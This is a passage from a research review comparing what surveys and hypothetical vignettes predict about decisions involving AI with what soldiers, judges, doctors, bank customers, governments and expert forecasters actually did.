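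Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most. With ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people, and the highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with the lowest. International regulation also increased trust. The officers did not care much which other countries had adopted the technology, although Lushenko had expected them to trust it more if adversaries used it.

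Lushenko derived most of his predictions from earlier research on the public, and most of them held, which fits Kertzer's finding. One difference was regulation, which earlier work had found did not affect the public's support for military AI.

The officers rated technologies already in use in a war, on tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection, but Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. He argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of command, but the experiment did not test this. He also acknowledges that a survey lacks the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. When he showed officers the same description twice, they gave the same rating 87% of the time, so a second survey would probably produce similar ratings. But officers can answer a questionnaire consistently and still behave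 differently in a war.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to a decision that soldiers actually make. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), respondents were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when respondents received more detail about the information behind a recommendation. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

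### Why the findings on trust differ

The public in nine countries sometimes preferred a machine's advice, the cadets cared little whether advice came from a machine or a person, and the Israeli personnel trusted a machine's advice less than a person's. Nationality and training may explain part of this variation, but the experiments also used different tasks.

In the aircraft task, accepting bad advice led to a wrong answer but no deaths, even hypothetical ones. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether to approve an imaginary attack, and they were most reluctant when it would cause the most harm. Among Lushenko's officers, civilian deaths also reduced trust more than anything else. The same officer could plausibly accept an AI's help in identifying an aircraft but hesitate over its recommendation to bomb a house.

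The amount of information also varied. People who glimpse an aircraft and have no skill at recognising it may sensibly defer to any adviser with good test results. Someone who must approve a strike on a system's recommendation, without seeing its evidence, may prefer an analyst who can be questioned. The Israeli respondents' preference for humans disappeared when they were given more detail, which supports this explanation.

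The studies also measure different things. Kahn and colleagues count people as averse to algorithms if they fail to follow correct advice. In the Israeli study, aversion means approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them than when people do. Soldiers who are averse in this second sense could be right, if the machine's recommendations were worse. Lushenko's experiment had no human adviser to compare with the AI, so it can show which features make officers trust a system more but not whether they trust it less than they would a person. Studies of civilians who take advice from AI have produced similarly mixed results, partly because their measures differ too.

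None of these studies gave the same task to cadets, senior officers and citizens in the same year, which would have separated the effects of rank from those of the task.

### Agreement on paper

Suppose a researcher repeats the invented survey about the bank's payments with 1,000 citizens. Of those who read that a journalist uncovered the incident, 72% would suspend the model, compared with 57% of those who read that the company came forward. The officials' figures were 70% and 55%, so the two groups give similar levels of support and show the same 15-point effect. If only 40% of officials favour suspension when a real incident occurs, regardless of who reported it, both surveys are wrong by about the same amount. Their agreement shows only that officials and citizens imagine the situation in similar ways.

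Similar answers from officials and the public may even be a reason to doubt that the answers show how officials behave at work. A short vignette leaves out colleagues, briefings and ministers, and without them officials may answer much as citizens do, using general values and common sense.

Even if officials and the public answer differently, the officials' answers may not be the better guide to real decisions. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but neither group has faced a real enemy aircraft with an AI's recommendation on the screen.

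In real operations, soldiers have both rejected correct information from automated systems and relied on systems that were failing. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In 2003, according to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because the units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings. A questionnaire for individual soldiers would not have reproduced the crew's stress or the units' routines.

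The same problem arises with Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. A commenter on Schneier's post quoted a passage from the Israeli study about reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the campaign and that operators approved some in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wondered whether the personnel in the experiments behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept.

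If the reports were right, the survey answers predicted operators' behavior poorly. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders' rules determined much of how AI was used before any operator saw a target, and an operator's distrust of machines would have had little effect. In either case, a forecaster who knew only that soldiers are wary of AI would probably have underestimated how much the military would use it.

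The number of attacks depends on how many targets officers review as well as how readily they approve each one. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the targets that people proposed and only 40% of those that the AI proposed, they would approve 80 attacks a year under the old process and 7,300 with the AI. An experiment would correctly find strong algorithm aversion, even though the number of attacks would rise about ninetyfold.

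Simulations can bring researchers somewhat closer to observing real conduct. In a project published by the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers recorded the decisions participants made about lethal force in realistic simulations, some with the help of AI. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but the researchers contrast their approach with earlier work that relied on surveys alone. They concluded that people who work with such a system do not always take its data into account, although most research assumes that they do.

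### What officials do when nobody asks them to imagine

Some experiments observe what officials do without asking them hypothetical questions. Researchers send officials messages that appear to come from constituents, vary the sender at random and record who gets a reply. Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, combined the results of such experiments and found that officials replied less often to members of racial and ethnic minorities, a difference in treatment that few officials would report in a survey.

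Officials may also misjudge how much their own organisations will let them do. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim and the public policy scholar Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. The trials gave officials direct evidence of what worked in their own city, but the cities later adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

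The strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of which changes a city adopted. Whether the city had already been sending the letter or message before the trial mattered much more. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing communications and 12% of those that required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. When a city already sends a tax reminder every year, staff can swap in the better wording, but someone has to take responsibility for a new reminder once the trial is over.

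A vignette would probably have suggested instead that strong evidence persuades officials. If a researcher asked city managers whether they would adopt a letter that raised tax payments by 1% or by 10%, most would surely be keener on the 10% letter. Their answers might be sincere, but they would describe what the managers think a city ought to do, and whether the city does it depends on whether it is someone's job.

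The same may be true of AI policy. Officials may tell a researcher that they would require companies to report serious incidents within three days. A ministry that already collects reports of cyberattacks could add a line to its form, while one that collects no such reports would need staff, a budget and perhaps a new law. It would help a forecaster to know which kind of ministry it is before asking what its officials think. But the cities' decisions were small and routine, so they are weaker evidence about a crisis, when leaders may bypass procedures that normally slow them down.

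### Language models in place of officials

Senior officials are few and busy, so some researchers have considered asking a language model to answer in their place. They instruct the model to act as, say, a national security adviser, give it the scenario and record its choice. They can repeat this a thousand times with small changes, which is far more than any group of officials would agree to.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with models simulating the teams' responses in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed considerably at a general level but differed significantly in particular actions and in strategy, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it chose for the team directly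 or first wrote out a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were shallow, and the players agreed far too easily.

Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. The simulations therefore could not show how a crisis would differ under a cautious minister and a reckless one.

Lamparth and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The best models are now far more capable and may imitate experts much more closely. But the experts were playing a game, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any errors in their play. To test whether models predict real decisions, researchers need to compare the models' answers with real decisions, such as which letters the 30 cities went on to send. They would also have to use cases that were not in the model's training data, since it might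 otherwise repeat the known outcome.

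## Whether people use AI advice as they say they would

Taking a machine's advice is the decision about AI that researchers can observe most easily, because people can receive a recommendation in a laboratory, a bank or a clinic and act on it the same day. Researchers have also often asked people whether they would rather rely on a machine or a person. People's answers don't always match their behaviour, and researchers disagree about why.

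### Two measures of reliance

The simpler measure is a question about preference. A researcher asks whom people would rather consult about an investment, a person or an algorithm, and reports the share who choose each. (Researchers in this field use "algorithm" for any fixed procedure that calculates an answer, from a simple average to a modern AI model.)

The other measure, weight on advice, records how far people change their minds. Each participant makes an estimate, receives advice and can then revise the estimate:

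weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a participant looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 140 pounds. An adviser says 160, and the participant settles on 149. The participant has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight on advice is 0.45. A final estimate of 146 would give 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

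The measure can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, even though hearing an adviser agree may make a person much more confident. An average of 0.45 can mean that everyone moved a little less than halfway toward the advice, or that 45 people in 100 adopted it and the rest ignored it. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions, for which researchers usually count how often the final decision matches the advice.

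People's stated preferences can differ from the weight they give advice, even if everyone answers honestly. If each of 100 people would give a person's advice a weight of 0.31 and an algorithm's 0.30, all 100 might say they prefer the person. A survey would then show a unanimous preference for people over machines, even though the two advisers would have almost the same influence.

### Appreciation and aversion

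Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used weight on advice to test whether people distrust machines. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the others read that it was the earlier participants' average. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

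The pattern was similar when participants forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues call this tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from a machine "algorithm appreciation".

They also showed the materials of the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, and offered them a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. These researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm, but participants gave it about 0.11 less. Most of the researchers would have known the literature on algorithm aversion, which led them to predict the wrong direction.

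In an influential 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even over a human forecaster who did worse. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it more often than their own judgment, and that later writers have wrongly cited the paper as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms.

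Algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and a stranger's. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. Officials deciding whether to trust an AI system may have more in common with these professionals than with the online volunteers.

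### Preferring one adviser and following another

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants' preferences matched their behaviour. Some participants had to choose their adviser before receiving any advice, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events and offered them advice from different sources. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects. None of these preferences affected how persuasive they found the advice, which depended on how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, reports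 that people in earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, whatever the source, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average.

A forecaster who relied on those stated preferences would therefore have predicted differences between advisers that did not exist in practice. In a 2024 working paper, Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund argue more generally that people show aversion to algorithms when they respond to hypothetical situations and appreciation when they make real judgments. Sunstein and Gaffe find this evidence suggestive in their law review article *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024). They give the example of an official deciding whether to use an algorithm to screen travellers for security risks. People might prefer human judgment in a survey, but an official with an accurate algorithm might well use it. They leave open whether the difference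 applies to all decisions or only to some kinds.

If Logg and Schlund are right, surveys understate how much people will rely on AI. A recent meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises, seems to suggest the opposite. It separates studies in which people evaluate advice as bystanders from studies in which they decide whether to follow it. Bystanders rated human and AI advice about equally. Decision-makers preferred human advice, although less so when the matter felt remote from their own lives. For example, people rated health plans written by AI as highly as those from humans but were more likely to adopt the human ones.

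The contradiction depends on what counts as a decision. The meta-analysis treats people as decision-makers if they have to accept or reject a recommendation. That includes someone who reads about an imaginary illness and says whether they would adopt a doctor's plan, an answer that has no consequences and that Logg and Schlund would call hypothetical. Because the category doesn't separate real choices from hypothetical ones, the finding cannot show that people turn to humans when a choice becomes real.

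Both claims could be true. When a vignette asks people to act on health advice, many may imagine a trusted professional and strongly prefer that person. That preference might be weaker when they have actual advice in front of them. Testing this would require dividing the decision-maker studies by whether participants bore the consequences of their choices.

The finding about remoteness also limits what the laboratory results can show. Guessing a stranger's weight matters very little to the guesser, and in the first experiment by Logg and colleagues an accurate answer earned only a ticket in a raffle for $10. The judgment is real in that the person makes it and can be right or wrong, but it only loosely resembles a decision about an investment or a medical treatment. People might accept a machine's advice on small matters and want a human's on large ones.

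### Investment advice at a German bank

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this with money at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In autumn 2021 their assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches and showed them ten real personal loans from an online lending platform. For each loan, customers could invest €100 or keep it. At least a tenth of the customers would win a lottery that paid out the result of one of their decisions.

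Each customer decided on all ten loans, received a recommendation for each and then decided again. One group received recommendations from an AI model that had predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time in testing. Another received them from a banker who saw the AI's risk assessment and then decided what to recommend. The third group received the same advice from the banker without learning that AI was involved.

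Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often (plus or minus about 9) when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI alone advised them. That estimate adjusts for loans on which the two recommendations differed. On the four loans where they were identical, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without. The gap was about 21 points for riskier loans and about 9 points for safer ones, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Customers who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so the presence of a person seems to be what mattered to them.

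The customers invested money that the researchers had given them, and might have been more careful with their own savings. The descriptions of the advisers also differed. Customers read how accurate the AI was, but they read only about the banker's experience and financial interest in giving good advice.

Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment with 87 usable participants, who had money at stake. Before receiving any advice, participants estimated how often a banker, an AI and a banker using AI would be right. They put the AI at around 70% and the banker lower. The researchers then told everyone that their adviser, either the AI or the banker using it, was right about 70% of the time, and gave everyone identical recommendations. Participants still followed the advice about 7 percentage points more often when it came from the banker using AI, and their beliefs about accuracy did not explain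 the difference.

A survey that asked only which adviser was more accurate would have missed the banker's influence and overestimated how readily people would follow the AI alone. Yang and colleagues think the banker's presence was reassuring. Participants who felt unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust in the banker who used AI, and those who reported more emotional trust followed the advice more often. However, participants reported their trust after deciding, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

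The bank experiment shows that aversion to algorithms does not always disappear when decisions become real. Its result is easier to reconcile with the laboratory results when the human alternatives are compared. Sunstein and Gaffe report that people tend to prefer the human when researchers describe that person as an expert, and the algorithm when the person is a random stranger. Logg and colleagues offered participants the guesses of other volunteers, while the bank offered customers a banker.

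### When a mistake costs money

Stakes may also affect how well people use advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them change their answers. Some workers received a fixed payment. Others had a bonus and lost part of it for each mistake, $0.80 of $2 in the high-stakes half of the task and $0.10 of $1 in the other half.

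The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which made following it blindly no better than tossing a coin. Workers with high stakes were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and about as good at resisting it when it was wrong. Workers with low stakes were worse than those on fixed pay at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes people use AI advice more appropriately.

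The effects were very small, though, and the analysis covered only 85 workers. Overall accuracy was 49% among those who could lose money and 48% among those who could not, so the experiment is better evidence that stakes change behaviour than that they improve decisions.

It also contrasts with a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, which Haduong and Smith discuss. The survey found that the pressure of responsibility led managers to use AI advice less appropriately, but it asked about their behaviour rather than observing it. The managers were also experts with real responsibilities, while the online workers stood to lose less than $3 each, so either the method or the people could explain the difference in results.

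### Following a robot that had failed

In robotics research, people have responded very differently to imagined and staged emergencies. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide participants to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit. All 26 participants followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had seen it fail minutes earlier.

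In the same team's earlier experiments with virtual mazes, people lost much of their trust in a robot that had guided them badly and were much less likely to use it again. Based on those results, one would have expected many people to ignore a faulty robot in a fire.

Only 13 people had seen the robot fail, so the true rate of following it could be as low as about 75%, but even at that rate people would be much less cautious than they were in the mazes. Participants may have assumed that a university would not let its own robot lead them into danger. People might assume the same about a robot installed by a building's owner, so the result could still be relevant to real emergencies. In further tests with small groups, the robot pointed participants to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in.

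Participants in the virtual mazes had to act, not merely say what they would do. Advocates of wargames prefer such simulations to surveys, but the results were still misleading. The staged emergency added smoke, noise and a machine in the same room, any of which might explain the different result.

### Judges and doctors

Judges in parts of the United States receive scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The scores usually come from a simple checklist, not a modern AI model, but the question of whether a professional will defer to a calculation is the same.

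Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave judges written descriptions of a defendant, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a poor one.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent crimes. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But they often departed from the scores for young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending but have traditionally been treated leniently because courts consider them less to blame. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

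Both the vignettes and the court records show that scores influence judges and that judges apply them selectively. Researchers could have found the leniency towards young defendants by varying the defendant's age in a vignette, but they could not have found that judges' use of the scores would decline over the years, because each judge in such an experiment sees a new tool only once.

Doctors have also used AI differently in written cases and in clinics. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors trained in AI diagnosed patients from written descriptions, with advice from a chatbot. They trusted the chatbot too much, and those given advice with deliberate errors made considerably worse diagnoses than those given sound advice.

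In the same year, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on an AI assistant that checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. In a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, clinicians who had the assistant made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. But at first they relied on it too little, often leaving its most serious warnings unaddressed until the clinics coached them and began to monitor how they responded.

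In the trial, the doctors had time to read the advice and reason to think they should use it, while clinicians in Nairobi had queues of patients and could close a warning with a click. If a survey had asked those clinicians whether they would heed a serious warning about a patient, nearly all would surely have said yes. Yang and colleagues cite research in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers frequently discounted AI advice.

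### Telling an AI what you want, and showing it

The instructions people give an AI agent are a kind of stated preference. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared such instructions with people's past choices. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller hadn't thought to rule out.

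In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between 13 new pairs for them, and then made the new choices themselves. Any choice, by the person or an agent, could determine a cash bonus, so people had reason to choose carefully and write clear instructions. Ellis and Huang gave the same AI model different information about each person and counted how many of the person's new choices it predicted correctly.

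| Information about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Compared with having no information, the instructions improved the predictions by 6 points and past choices improved them by 9. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. When the lotteries were difficult to compare, two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The result held when Ellis and Huang replaced the model, Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4.

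An AI could write instructions nearly as useful as the choices themselves, so Ellis and Huang conclude that most of the gap comes from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's.

People whose choices were hard to reconcile with standard economic theory gained most from showing the agent their past choices instead of giving it instructions. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair has the same prizes, with each chance of winning divided by four, so under the theory the preference should not change. Each such reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions by about 4 points when they were based on instructions and by about 2.6 when they were based on choices. Few people would mention such a pattern in their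 instructions, because few know they follow it.

Participants also decided whether the agent should rely on their instructions or their choices. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most picked the method they expected to work better, but their expectations were often wrong. A survey that asks people how they want an AI to learn their preferences would therefore be a poor guide to which method would serve them best.

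Both rounds used similar lotteries, which favours past choices over instructions. Instructions may be more useful when the situation is new. A traveller who has only booked short flights has given an agent no evidence about layovers, but can still write that ten hours is too long. People had money at stake when they wrote the instructions, so the comparison isn't between hypothetical and real answers. Their instructions still reflected their preferences less accurately than their choices did. Economists recommend incentives to tell the truth in surveys, but these don't help people describe preferences they cannot put into words.

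### Which way surveys err

Surveys seem to understate reliance on AI more often than they overstate it. Logg and Schlund's comparison and the staged fire both suggest this, and the specialists who predicted the results of the attraction experiment also underestimated reliance. But beliefs about accuracy would have overstated how readily bank customers would follow an AI without a banker, and a survey of clinicians would probably have overstated their attention to warnings. Surveys can also exaggerate how much the source of advice matters, as stated preferences did in forecasting.

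The wording of a question can determine whether a survey understates or overstates how many people would use an algorithm. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) reports preliminary findings that people are about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they know nothing about either. Many more choose the algorithm when given a very short description of the data it uses. Suppose 60% of people would really use an algorithm for some task, but 50% choose it in a survey without the description and 75% in a survey with it. The first survey understates use by 10 points, and the second overstates it by 15.

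Feedback on accuracy also affects whether people prefer algorithms, but studies disagree about the direction. In studies where people predict an outcome from several clues, they preferred algorithms before receiving feedback and human forecasts afterwards. Studies of forecasts that extend a series of past figures found the opposite. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) suggests that this may be because the first group of studies asked people for their preferences, while the second measured how far they followed advice. If so, a survey could be wrong about whether feedback raises or lowers people's trust in algorithms, as well as about how much they trust them.

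A hypothetical survey could identify what makes people accept an algorithm even if it misjudged how many would use one, much as the Swiss citizenship survey estimated effects better than levels. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic matters. The options varied in how much control they left to the person and how good the results would be. People showed little aversion to algorithms as such, but both control and results affected their choices, to different degrees in the two settings. To confirm that these features matter in practice, researchers would need to vary them in a service that people actually use.

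Attitudes also change as the technology does. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss 2019 research in which people thought algorithms were unsuited to predicting how funny a joke would be or recommending a romantic partner. By 2024, algorithms could predict a person's taste in jokes better than humans could, and many people used dating apps that relied on algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe call it an open question whether people would still see these tasks the same way. The gap between what people say and what they do could change too, so a correction estimated from studies of simple statistical models may not apply to questions about AI agents in 2026.

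## What experts and officials told surveys about AI, and what governments did

Researchers can see within minutes whether someone follows a machine's advice, but they may wait years to see whether a government does what a survey led them to expect. In 2026 a few surveys about AI came shortly before events that their answers could be checked against, one of them by two days. Most of the questions asked experts what would happen or which uses of AI governments should forbid, and few asked respondents to imagine their own decisions. Hypothetical bias was therefore less of a problem than it is with shoppers or recruiters, but the wording of the questions mattered a great deal.

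### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting monthly forecasts about AI from a fixed panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

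Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and a rule for deciding the outcome. Experts give a probability, or a low, middle and high estimate of some quantity, and explain their reasoning. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. It scores yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 25% chance. If she reports 25%, her expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. If she says 50% to sound alarmed, her score will be 0.25 whatever happens. She does best by reporting what she believes, so she has much less reason to exaggerate than in an ordinary survey. The incentive is weaker for distant events,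 because a forecast about 2040 can't win a prize until then. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that large prizes for the top scorers can encourage extreme answers.

Of the experts who agreed to join, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18%. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about risks from AI. The institute gives more weight to underrepresented groups. This barely changed the results, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

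The institute prefers to use outside evidence, such as official statistics, to decide what happened. If there is none, it can appoint independent experts or ask the panel for an estimate on the date in question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that when a question is vague, forecasters who disagreed can each claim to have been right. They drafted their questions carefully but still dropped one about AI in classrooms because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

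*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring on a suggested figure among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise.

### The export controls of June 2026

In its ninth survey, open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

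Experts who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already chosen to hold back its Mythos model, and that the EU would gain new powers over AI models in August. Those who expected a late one thought companies' own restraint would take the place of government action. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a firm may publish it.

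On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The directive did not count as a yes because Anthropic had already released both models, and the question concerned only the initial release. If it had counted, it would have come remarkably early, because a 25% chance by 2028, spread evenly over time, is only 1% to 2% a month.

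The forecast may still prove accurate, since it was about a narrower event. But an official who took "25% by 2028" as the chance that a government would force a leading model off the market would have been badly unprepared for what happened in June. The misreading is easy to make, and the institute's own heading refers to a government that "restricts an AI release", without the word "initial".

The experts' reasons predicted what the government did better than their numerical forecasts. Those who expected a late restriction had said that governments regulate use more readily than publication, and the directive did restrict the use of models that were already public. A reader who looked only at the median forecast would have missed this reasoning and might have concluded that these experts expected governments to do little.

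The institute said it would watch whether GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, met the criteria. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the model's release at the government's request. This time the restriction did affect an initial release, but a request is not a directive, and a company that agrees to one could be showing the restraint that some experts expected to replace government action. The question was still open when the institute published its results, and the GPT-5.6 case is unlikely to settle it for everyone. The government issued an order in the earlier episode and influenced a first release in this one, but neither episode clearly involved an order that limited a first release.

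Informal pressure may also remain hidden. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government early access to powerful models. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), that access can begin up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. If a company delays a model after a private conversation, the institute may never learn of it, and the question could stay unresolved while governments influence one release after another.

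A second, broader question might have helped, such as whether official action would make any leading model unavailable to the public for at least a week. It would have resolved yes before the end of June. But someone would have had to think of it in May, when the obvious way for a government to restrict a model was to stop its release.

Experts may also misjudge what will make governments act, though the June directive is only weak evidence of this. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. The June directive followed concerns about cybersecurity, without a serious AI accident. But the experts were thinking about how the world would govern AI by 2035,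 and the directive's restriction lasted less than three weeks.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The panel also forecasts what AI will be able to do, and some of these forecasts are easier to check. In its second survey, in 2025, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

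On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

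The proof favours some experts' forecasts over others, though it does not show that any of them were wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2027 at 20% or more, and another quarter at 3% or less, so the first group thought the event at least six times as likely as the second did. Once the question resolves as yes, a forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better, while the median forecast of 10% will score 0.81 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.94. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts, so asking them instead would not have helped much.

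One expert had called the Riemann hypothesis especially well suited to exploration with AI. But a mathematician on the panel thought current AI could not do such creative work at all, and others believed AI would first need a new architecture. Specialist knowledge made these objections persuasive but not correct.

The question resolves as yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Some experts had given low probabilities partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Two years from the release of the proof is November 2028. The question does not require an award, so an earlier statement from the institute would be enough. But if the institute said nothing official until November 2028, the 2027 question would resolve as no, even though AI had helped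 to solve the problem more than a year before the deadline.

The panel has underestimated AI in other cases, including two in the table from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
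| What will be the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test? | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
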